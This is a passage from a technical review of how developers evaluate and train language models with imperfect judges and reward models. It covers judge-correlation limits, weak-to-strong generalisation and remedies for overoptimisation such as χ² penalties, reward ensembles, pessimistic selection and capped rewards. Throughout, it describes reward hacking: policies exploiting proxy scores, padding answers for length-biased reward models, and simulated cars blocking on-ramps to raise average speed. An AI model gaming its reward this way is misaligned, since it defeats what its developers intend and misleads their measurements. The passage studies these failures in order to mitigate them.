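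Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, show that a high correlation is hard to get in the case developers care about most, which is assessing a new model that may be better than any available judge. They consider pass/fail scores. Let b be the share of the model's outputs that truly pass, and let the agreement be the share on which the judge's verdict matches the truth. Their theorem is that

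if 0.5 ≤ agreement ≤ b, then ρ² ≤ 0.5

The factor 1/(1 − ρ²) is then at most 2, so the judge can at best halve the number of true labels needed. They also prove that no other unbiased method that uses only the verdicts and the true labels, without modeling how these depend on the prompt, can beat the weighted estimate above.

An example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and a judge grades 90 of the 100 answers correctly, so each makes ten mistakes. In the most useful case, the judge catches all ten of the model's failures but also rejects ten correct answers, so half of its rejections are wrong. Then ρ² is 0.44, and the labels are as useful as 1.8 times as many would be without the judge. A judge that passed every answer would also be right about 90 of them, but it would add no information.

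If the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model, the limit rises. With half as many mistakes, it is 4 instead of 2.

Without correction, a judge weaker than the models it scores can reverse their ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of yes/no questions correctly, and two better models answer 85% and 90% correctly, including every question the judge gets right. If a developer uses the judge's answers as the key, the first model scores 95% and the second scores 90%. The second model scores lower because it disagrees with the judge more often, always on questions the judge got wrong.

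Dorner and colleagues tested their limit on MMLU, using one model's answers to grade another's, and on MT-Bench, a chatbot test in which experts compare answers. With pass/fail verdicts, the best possible factor stayed below 2, often well below it, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using the probability that Llama-3.1-405B gave to each answer, instead of its verdict, raised the factor to slightly above 2 for a model 5% less accurate than the judge. Earlier studies had found that corrections of this kind rarely added more than 50% to the effective number of labels.

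The theorem doesn't apply when judging is much easier than doing the task. Checking a proof line by line can be easier than finding it, and a judge with access to the full patient record may spot errors that a stronger summariser makes. Dorner and colleagues also exempt tasks with plenty of data for training a specialised judge. Cheap scores can still be very valuable in these cases, but a developer needs some true labels to tell whether a task is one of them.

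### When cheap preferences reduce the expert data needed for training

A developer who mixes 100 expert comparisons with 10,000 cheap ones will get a policy close to what the cheap labellers want, because their labels dominate the loss. *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* (Zhu, De Souza and colleagues, 2025) uses the two kinds of data in separate stages and gives conditions under which this reduces the number of expert labels needed.

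Let π\*(x) be the distribution of answers to prompt x that the expert's preferences imply, and π̂(x) the one that the cheap labellers' preferences imply. Zhu and colleagues illustrate the conditions with an experienced doctor as the expert and a student doctor as the cheap labeller:

- *Same groupings.* The two treat the same pairs of prompts as equivalent: π\*(x₁) = π\*(x₂) if and only if π̂(x₁) = π̂(x₂). The student sorts patients into the same groups as the expert, even if the student then treats some groups wrongly.
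- *Same repertoire.* Every distribution of answers that the expert gives to some prompt is one that the student gives to some prompt: π\*(X) ⊆ π̂(X), where X is the set of all prompts. The student knows all the right treatments but may match them to the wrong patients.
- *Few dimensions.* A small number D of coordinates is enough to describe all these distributions. Formally, there is a one-to-one map φ from a bounded region of D-dimensional space whose outputs include π̂(X), and nearby points correspond to nearby distributions in both directions.
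- *Smooth correction.* If the student answers two prompts similarly, the expert doesn't answer them very differently: d(π\*(x₁), π\*(x₂)) ≤ L · d(π̂(x₁), π̂(x₂)), where d measures the distance between distributions and L is a constant.

Under these conditions, the expert's policy is the student's policy with one extra component. The developer first trains a model on the cheap comparisons to convert each prompt into D coordinates and those coordinates into an answer. The developer then freezes both parts of the model and uses the expert comparisons to train only an adapter between them, which moves each set of coordinates to where the expert would put it.

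The saving comes from the smaller number of dimensions. In the bounds that Zhu and colleagues prove, the number of expert labels grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, which is D when cheap data come first and otherwise the much larger dimension of a general-purpose text representation. As a rough illustration, dividing each dimension into ten steps produces 100 cells to learn about in two dimensions and 10²⁰ in twenty.

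A cautious labeller meets the conditions. In a simplified version of an example that Zhu and colleagues presented at the ICML conference, each prompt has two possible answers. The expert's log-odds of preferring one of them is a number t, which depends on the prompt and can take any value. The cheap labeller's log-odds is t/5, so when the expert chooses an answer 99.3% of the time, the cheap labeller chooses it only 73% of the time. Both labellers treat prompts with the same t alike and produce every possible level of preference, and the single coordinate t describes the preferences of both. The adapter therefore only has to learn to multiply the cheap labeller's log-odds by five.

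Crowdworkers without medical training are unlikely to meet the conditions. Suppose they give the same advice for a headache on waking and a headache after work, while the expert orders tests for the first patient only. The two prompts then have the same coordinates, so no adapter can give them different outputs. More crowd labels won't help, because the distinction is missing from all of them. If the student doctor blames stress for both headaches, the student's groupings also fail to match the expert's.

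These results are more useful for choosing cheap labellers than for forecasting savings. They compare two numbers of labels that are sufficient, so training without cheap data might need far fewer than the larger number. The proof also assumes enough cheap data to determine the frozen parts exactly, and a developer can't check the conditions without seeing how the expert responds to many prompts. In practice, a developer can ask whether the cheap labellers notice the distinctions that matter to the expert. If they do, a wrong response to those distinctions is fairly cheap to correct.

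### Training on a small amount of expert feedback

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, measured savings directly in two training experiments. In one, the small open model Qwen3-8B learned to write short stories. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan the first experiment for a research proposal on AI alignment. The same small model also served as the cheap grader. The "expert" was a stronger model that critiqued outputs in detail and scored them from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4.1 filled this role for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans.

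The baseline was to train each policy directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 of them. This raised the expert's average score by 39 points for the stories and 18 for the plans. The table shows what share of that gain each cheaper method recovered and how many times fewer expert judgements it used.

| Training signal | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert scores every output | 100% | 100% |
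| Cheap grader with the expert's instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Cheap grader with improved instructions | up to 35%, 50 times fewer | up to 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Cheap grader fine-tuned on critiques | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer; 100%, 3 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |

For the third row, either a strong model turned the expert's critiques into a grading rubric, or the researchers put example critiques in the grader's prompt. Both are in-context learning, which leaves the grader's parameters unchanged. For Haiku, the grader recovered 35% with the expert feedback and 39% without any improved instructions (the row above), so the feedback added nothing.

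Fine-tuning worked much better. Ye and Benton trained the grader to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores, then collected new critiques of the policy's latest stories every few hundred steps. With Qwen, when the grader was trained only on the expert's numerical scores, the policy began to overoptimise within 200 steps of every grader update, even though this grader had as much data as the most heavily trained of the others. A critique contains far more information than a score, and the grader seems to have needed that information to judge unfamiliar stories.

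It also mattered which outputs the expert judged. When Ye and Benton restarted Qwen's training from the base policy, graders from the second and third rounds of feedback recovered the whole gain. The grader from the first round, which was based only on feedback about the base policy's stories, did not. All three agreed with the expert about equally well near the base policy. An expert judgement of an output from later in training can therefore be more useful than one from the start.

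Checking the grader also used up expert judgements. Reliably measuring the grader's correlation with the expert took about 1,000 of them, and in the in-context experiments most of the expert judgements went to such tests and to checking for overoptimisation. A developer with only a few hundred expert judgements could not have run these procedures as designed.

Human review can still be expensive after a tenfold saving. *GDPval* puts the cost of a professional's review of a piece of work at $86, so 100,000 reviews would cost $8.6 million and 10,000 would cost $860,000. Written critiques would probably cost more. The savings also might not be the same if people wrote the critiques, since a model's critiques may be easier for another model to imitate. The study covers two tasks, with one or two runs of each method.

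### Sending the hard cases to people

The hospital example gave clinicians a random sample of summaries, but a developer can often do better by sending them more of the cases on which the judge is unreliable. Suppose 80% of patients have routine notes, on which the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, and 20% have complicated notes, on which it is 1. The average error is the same in both groups, and the judge's scores are abundant. The best plan divides the clinician scores in proportion to each group's share of patients multiplied by its standard deviation, which is 0.16 for routine notes and 0.20 for complicated ones. Of 100 clinician scores, 44 go to routine notes and 56 to complicated ones, which gives as precise an estimate as 179 scores on randomly chosen cases.

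The developer must still weight the groups by their true shares. The clinicians must also score some routine cases, because otherwise nobody will notice when the judge starts to fail on them. Dorner and colleagues found that, for leading models, a judge rarely improved on this kind of divided sampling by more than a factor of two, so their limit seems to hold here too.

Choosing which cases to give a human label is harder in training, because a label's value depends on how it changes the finished reward model. For *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), Miranda and colleagues collected about 10,000 comparisons with labels from both people and a language model, and trained reward models on many different mixtures of the two kinds of label. They then fitted a predictor of a reward model's performance based on which comparisons had human labels, and used it to choose a mixture. Reward models trained on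 the chosen mixtures scored 7% to 13% higher on RewardBench than those trained on only human or only model labels.

Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or with moderate safety concerns. This makes sense if the language model already does well on easy prompts and people also make many mistakes on the hardest ones. But fitting the predictor required human labels on the whole dataset, so routing saves money only if the same predictor works on later datasets. Miranda and colleagues found that it also worked on other preference datasets.

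Simpler ways of choosing cases may not help at all. Ye and Benton gave the cheap grader the expert's critiques of the outputs on which its repeated scores varied most, or on which its scores differed most from the expert's. Neither method brought the grader's scores closer to the expert's than choosing outputs at random. These tests put only a few critiques in the grader's prompt, so careful selection might matter more for fine-tuning.

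### Weak-to-strong generalisation

A developer may also have no reliable labels to add. In 2023 Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this case in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, as a small-scale model of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a weak model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a strong model on those imperfect labels. They then measured the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

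(strong model on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model on correct labels − weak model)

If the weak model is 60% accurate, and the strong model reaches 78% when trained on the weak model's labels but would have reached 90% with correct labels, the share of the gap recovered is 18/30, or 60%. Ye and Benton adapted this measure by using the expert's scores in place of correct labels.

GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks when the training also encouraged it to trust its own confident answers. The method recovered much less of the gap between the weaker model and GPT-4 trained on correct labels when the task was predicting which chatbot answer people prefer, as reward models do.

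The strong model already has useful concepts from pretraining, and the weak labels mainly indicate which of them to use. The strong model can therefore outperform its supervisor, as long as the supervisor's mistakes are mostly random rather than systematic.

In 2024 Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur made part of this precise for problems where the model predicts a number. Measuring every error as an average squared difference, they proved that

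student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between student and supervisor

The proof treats each predictor as a point in space. Suppose the predictors the student can learn form a convex set (one that contains every average of its members) and the truth lies in that set. Training moves the student to the point of the set nearest the supervisor. The lines from that point to the supervisor and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90°, so the inequality follows from Pythagoras's theorem. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the student's predictions differ from the supervisor's by 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.18.

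A developer can measure the disagreement without any correct labels, which would make this a very cheap test. But the guarantee fails if the truth lies outside what the student can learn during fine-tuning, and checking that requires correct labels. The guaranteed improvement is also zero for a model flexible enough to reproduce the supervisor's labels exactly, since the disagreement is then zero. Llama came close to this case in the earlier experiments with wrong answer keys, where it appeared to memorise whatever labels it received.

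## Methods that limit the harm from proxy error

Labels that measure the true objective can improve a proxy, but some error always remains, so developers also try to limit the harm it causes. They can restrict how much the policy changes, treat uncertain scores with caution, cap the scores, or collect new data where the proxy is most likely to fail.

### Penalties on movement

The KL penalty is the standard remedy, but the evidence on it appears to conflict. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted much like early stopping and didn't improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence. But in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) raised the penalty's weight from 0.01 to 0.1 and got a better chat model with a lower proxy score.

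The two results are compatible because Fu and colleagues compared runs of the same length, and a heavier penalty keeps the policy closer to the base policy for longer. The penalty can also fail completely when the proxy's scores are heavy-tailed.

*Correlated Proxies* argues for a different penalty, based on a new definition of reward hacking. A reward counts as a proxy only if it has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward over the base policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower average true reward than the base policy.

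This definition of reward hacking is narrower than the one used so far. In Wahi's example with five outputs, the best policy for proxy A at λ = 0.05 had an average true reward of 0.40. That is far below the peak of 0.67, but it isn't reward hacking under this definition because it is above the base policy's 0.31.

The definition leads to a guarantee. If each reward is measured in its own standard deviations over the base policy's outputs, then

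true gain ≥ [ proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) ] / ρ

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance from the base policy. Calculating it means dividing each output's probability under the optimised policy by its probability under the base policy, averaging these ratios over the optimised policy's outputs, and subtracting 1.

The proof splits the proxy into ρ times the true reward and a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, optimisation can raise the average of the remainder by at most √(1 − ρ²) · √χ², so any further gain in the proxy must come from the true reward.

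The developer can therefore maximise the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ². The multiple is √(1 − ρ²) times the proxy's standard deviation, so a better proxy needs a weaker penalty.

For Wahi's proxy A, ρ is 0.93 and the multiple is 0.12. The best policy then produces output c 73% of the time, d 23% and e 4%. Its average true reward is 0.75, above the formula's guaranteed minimum of 0.63. With a KL penalty, the average is at most 0.67, whatever the penalty's weight.

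The χ² penalty increases far more than the KL penalty when optimisation makes a rare output much more common. If the base policy produces an output once in a million samples and the optimised policy produces it once in a hundred, that output adds 0.09 to the KL divergence but 100 to χ².

### Penalising visited states instead of actions

*Correlated Proxies* also changes what the penalty compares. The usual KL penalty compares the actions the two policies choose in each situation. But in a task with many steps, small changes in each action can add up to a very different outcome. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the base policy's actions, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

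The proposed penalty compares how often the two policies reach each state and take each action there. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the difference by training a classifier to predict which policy a visit came from. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, this comparison is the same as comparing the policies' action distributions, so only the choice between KL and χ² matters.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better. The glucose and traffic figures are in thousands.

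| Training | Glucose | Pandemic | Traffic | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | −12.26 | −2.28 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −599.0 | −29.57 | −57.38 | 9.16 |
| Proxy, KL on actions | −73.4 | −12.20 | −1.33 | 16.81 |
| Proxy, χ² on states and actions | −47.6 | −11.17 | −1.15 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −43.4 | −2.65 | −0.93 | not run |

Both penalties prevented disastrous outcomes in every task. In the traffic task, the proxy was average speed, and without a penalty the self-driving cars blocked motorway on-ramps so that traffic already on the motorway could go faster. In the glucose task, penalising states made a large difference, achieving 86% of the gain from training on the true reward. In the chatbot task, the χ² and KL results differed by less than the KL runs differed from each other.

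The pandemic policy achieved only 11% of the possible gain. Its proxy left out the political downsides of some decisions, and staying close to the base policy doesn't supply the missing information. Staying close also doesn't correct errors on common outputs, such as those of Wahi's proxy B.

### Averaging several reward models

Another approach is to train several reward models and combine their scores. Coste and colleagues ran an early test of this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi report in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) that simply averaging the scores brought only limited improvement in that test, which is one reason to try more cautious combinations, such as using the lowest score.

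Suppose three reward models score a good answer 5, 5 and 4, and an exploit 9, 4 and 2. The exploit has the higher average (5 compared with 4.7), but the good answer has the higher minimum (4 compared with 2). If we rank answers by their minimum score, an exploit needs a high score from every model to rank highly.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging reward models works if the models are independent draws from a training process whose errors average to zero on every output. A policy optimised for the average of n such models then approaches the true reward of a policy optimised for the true reward directly, with the gap shrinking at a rate of 1/√n.

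The proof uses an earlier bound on the loss, which is proportional to the proxy's root-mean-square error. Averaging n models with independent errors divides that error by √n, so using four times as many models halves the bound.

Reward models trained on the same labels share some of their errors, and averaging the models does not reduce those shared errors. If each model's error has a shared part with a standard deviation of 0.3 and an independent part with a standard deviation of 0.4, one model has a root-mean-square error of 0.50, the average of four has 0.36, and the average of sixteen has 0.32. Adding more models cannot bring the error below 0.30.

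If all the reward models favor long answers, the policy can still raise its score by padding, even when that score is the minimum across the models, because every model scores the padded answer too high. Disagreement between the models also stays low, so the developer can't use it to detect the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues reported this limit of ensembles in their 2023 paper, *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking*.

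Scoring each output with five models also takes five times as much compute. A method called WARM avoids this by averaging the models' parameters into a single model.

### Pessimistic selection

Best-of-n sampling can't make any output more than n times as common as it is under the base policy. The proxy's mean squared error over the selected outputs is therefore at most n times its value over the base policy's outputs. If the root-mean-square error is ε over the base policy's outputs, it can grow to at most ε√n after selection. With ε = 0.05 and rewards between 0 and 1, that limit is 0.2 at n = 16 and 0.5 at n = 100.

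Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that in the worst case the loss from best-of-n really does grow with √n. They propose a replacement that draws n outputs and gives each one a weight:

weight = (proxy score − c) / β, or 0 if the score is below c

The developer chooses β, and the algorithm sets the cutoff c so that the weights average 1. It then goes through the outputs, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts.

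For example, four summaries might have proxy scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. If β is 0.2, the cutoff is 0.33, and the method returns the summaries in the ratio 0 : 8 : 21 : 71. If β is 0.1, it always returns the summary that scored 0.9, as best-of-4 would.

With a large sample, the pessimistic method gives almost the same outputs as training with a χ² penalty. It also limits how common any output can become. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.01, no output becomes more than about 100 times as common as under the base policy, however many samples the developer draws. Suppose the base policy writes a top-scoring exploit once in a million samples. Best-of-1,000,000 would return it for 63% of prompts, while the pessimistic method would return it for at most about one in 10,000.

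Huang and colleagues compared the methods using 8,192 samples per prompt for each. The policy was Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, and the task was GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems. With the weakest reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base policy, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method raised it by 12.4%.

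This comparison favours the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for each task but kept n at 8,192. A developer who tuned n would avoid some of the damage from best-of-n. Many of the differences on the other tasks were not statistically significant. The pessimistic method's main practical advantage is that a developer can add samples without much risk once β is set.

Some loss is unavoidable for any method that sees only the base policy's outputs and the proxy's scores. Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case it is at least

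¼ · ε · √C

where C is 1 plus the χ² divergence between the base policy and the better policy the developer hopes to match. If ε is 0.05 and C is 16, for example, the loss is at least 0.05. Reducing it further requires a better proxy or a better base policy.

### Bounded rewards

Developers can also change the scores before training on them. The simplest change is a cap. Suppose the base policy writes four kinds of output:

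| Output | Base probability | True reward | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 30% | 2 | 2 |
| Excellent | 9% | 4 | 4 |
| Exploit | 1% | 0 | 10 |

The next table gives the average true reward of the best policy with a KL penalty. The base policy averages 0.96.

| Reward used for training | λ = 1 | λ close to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy without a cap | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Proxy capped at 4 | 2.91 | 3.60 |
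| Proxy capped at 2 | 2.00 | 2.40 |
| True reward | 3.11 | 4.00 |

Without a cap on the score, the exploit comes to dominate the outputs. A cap at 4 prevents nearly all the damage, because the exploit then scores no higher than an excellent output and is nine times rarer than one at the start of training. A cap at 2 also stops the exploit from dominating, but it gives good and excellent outputs the same score, so training can't favour the excellent ones. The developer has to guess where the scores stop being reliable, and a cap set too low hides real differences in quality.

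Fu and colleagues use a smoother limit. They generate a reference response to each prompt from the base policy and train on

σ( r̂(policy's response) − r̂(reference response) )

The reward is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a labeller would prefer the policy's response to the reference, so it can't exceed 1. Raising the response's score from a tie with the reference to 1 point above it adds 0.23 to the reward, but raising it from 4 points above to 5 adds only 0.01.

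The sigmoid keeps the order of the outputs, so it doesn't change which one best-of-n selects. In training, it greatly weakens the incentive to improve outputs that are already excellent. Razin and colleagues showed that nearly equal scores can also slow training.

Fu and colleagues compared several remedies on Google's Gemma2-2B, running one pass of PPO over the same prompts for each. The length-adjusted win rates are measured against the base policy on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of chat responses. DeepSeek-V3 judged both tests.

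| Training reward | Win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw proxy score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| WARM, from five reward models | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| Score rescaled to between 0 and 1 | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Sigmoid of the difference from the reference | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Clipping may have failed because its ceiling depended on the running mean and could rise with the policy's scores, whereas the sigmoid's limit is fixed.

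The table makes the benefit look larger than it would be for a developer who stops training in time. The run on raw scores had a much better policy earlier, and Fu and colleagues report that the sigmoid did little to improve a run's best checkpoint. It mainly kept the policy good for longer. The training reward also levelled off during this period, so developers can use it to decide when to stop without collecting new human labels.

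The sigmoid's benefit depended on the model and the algorithm. On a second dataset, PPO with raw scores drove the win rate of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma2 to zero, while training with the sigmoid stayed stable. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar contrast. Qwen3-4B didn't collapse even with raw scores, so there was little instability for the sigmoid to prevent. The sigmoid also had a smaller effect with GRPO than with PPO.

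Fu and colleagues think this is because PPO, unlike GRPO, uses a second network called a critic to predict future rewards, and very large rewards make these predictions unstable. Their theorem gives little support for this explanation. It shows that the variance of the total reward is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ sets how much later rewards count, but this bound is one million at their setting of γ = 0.999.

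### New labels on current outputs

The methods above work with a given proxy. Another option is to change the proxy, as Stiennon and colleagues did by refitting the reward model to labels on the latest outputs.

Wolf and colleagues measured the effect over four rounds. In each round, the current policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model picked the better one. They then trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model and optimised a 410-million-parameter policy against it. In the first round, the gold reward fell below its starting level once the policy's KL divergence exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the gold reward stayed above its starting level even at high KL divergences.

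The best results came from training each reward model on the labels from all rounds so far. By the fourth round this meant four times as many labels as in the first, which explains part of the improvement. But a reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 labels also did much better than the first one, which had 1,000 labels as well. The source of the labels therefore matters as well as their number. (The match isn't perfect, because labels from earlier rounds helped to train the policy that wrote the newest responses.)

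Restarting each round of training from the base policy worked best. When training continued from the previous round's policy, that policy had often already overoptimised, and the new reward model couldn't undo the damage. This is a reason for caution about Gao and colleagues' extrapolation for refitting the proxy, in which they assumed that each stage could continue from the last without losing efficiency.

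Averaging the reward models from different rounds worked less well than pooling the labels from those rounds. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging did no better than using the newest model alone, but with 160-million-parameter models it nearly matched pooling by the fourth round.

Gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. The labels in this experiment were correct by definition, because the gold model's scores were the standard. But if real labellers like flattery, each retrained reward model will learn that preference from their labels on the newest responses. Wang and colleagues warn that repeated training can leave a policy and its evaluator with shared blind spots.

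### Telling excellent outputs from good ones

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate how much a proxy's mistakes matter at each level of quality. They measure true reward as a percentile among the base policy's outputs, and assume that the proxy's scores have the right distribution but may rank outputs in the wrong order. With a KL penalty of weight λ, an output at proxy percentile u (from 0 to 1) gets weight proportional to e^(u/λ).

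At λ = 0.1, a policy trained on a perfect proxy moves 1.3 nats from the reference policy, and its outputs are at the 90th percentile on average. That average falls only to 89.8 if the proxy reverses the order of the worse half of outputs, but to about 60 if it reverses the order of the better half.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a proxy only needs to rank the best outputs correctly. This holds in their examples because each mistake moves an output only within its own group, so a bad output never gets a top score. Proxy A in Wahi's example gave its highest score to a poor output, so a proxy must also keep bad outputs out of the top group.

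The base policy rarely writes excellent outputs, so Zhang and colleagues took examples from stronger models. A reward model trained directly on these examples could learn to reward the stronger models' style. The researchers used rubrics instead, because explicit criteria leave less room for irrelevant features. GPT-4.1 wrote a first rubric for each prompt, compared two strong responses, and added criteria that distinguished them. In the longer version of the method, it repeated the comparison and revision with the two responses that scored highest under the latest rubric.

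They used the rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO. The percentages below are win rates against Qwen3-8B, a finished model of the same size. "Good" responses came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The responses for the last row came from a wider set of strong models.

| Rubric | General | Finance | Health | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 31.3% | 37.2% | 21.7% | 0.300 |
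| Refined on one good pair | 33.5% | 39.1% | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Refined on one great pair | 36.8% | 42.2% | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Refined on four diverse great pairs | 39.7% | 49.6% | 34.4% | 0.351 |

The second and third rows use the same number of comparisons, so the extra three to four percentage points come from comparing better responses. The last row also uses more comparisons, so its gain isn't due to diversity alone. With four great pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the health win rate was already 31.4%.

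GPT-4.1 also picked the winners in the comparisons behind the win rates, so part of the improvement may be a closer fit to its preferences. HealthBench is a more independent check because medical experts wrote its criteria. Scores on HealthBench also rose when the rubrics came from great responses.
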